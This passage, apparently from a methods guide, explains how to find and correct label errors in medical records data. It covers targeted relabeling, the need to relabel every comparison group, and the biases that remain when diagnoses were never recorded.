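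Relabeling a whole dataset by hand takes a long time, but a targeted search can find most of the errors when a condition is rare. In the audit example with 10,000 older patients, 620 records had a related billing code or a positive label from at least one of two labelers, and these included 190 of the 200 cases. Relabeling those 620 records by hand would raise the sensitivity of the labels from 60% to 95% and remove all the false positives. At one to three minutes per record, this would take 10 to 31 hours, compared with 167 to 500 hours for all 10,000.

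The same search has to cover every group in the comparison. If people relabeled only the older patients, the labels would capture 95% of cases in older patients and 90% in younger patients, reversing the original gap. When there isn't enough time to relabel everything, the test set should usually come first, because it is smaller than the training set and because nobody can tell whether the other remedies have worked without reliable test labels.

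### Errors that remain after correction

All of these methods treat the human reading as correct. If readers overlook more cases in older patients' long notes, a correction based on their labels will carry the same bias, and so will a labeler trained on them. The methods also can't fix records that list a patient in the wrong group, and they don't help if one group's images are harder to interpret.

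Reading the records again can't recover a diagnosis that no doctor made. Suppose 20% of each of two groups have a disease, but doctors record 90% of the cases in one group and 70% in the other. Even if the labels were corrected to match the records perfectly, the estimated prevalences would be 18% and 14%. More human labels would narrow the confidence intervals around these wrong values, making the false gap look more certain.

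Finding the unrecorded cases requires information from outside the record, such as new tests. Goldstein and colleagues had this information because the health center had begun to offer a hepatitis C test to all adults. But only 24% of the patients without a code had a test result, and the estimate for the rest depends on the assumption that they were as likely to be infected as those who were tested.
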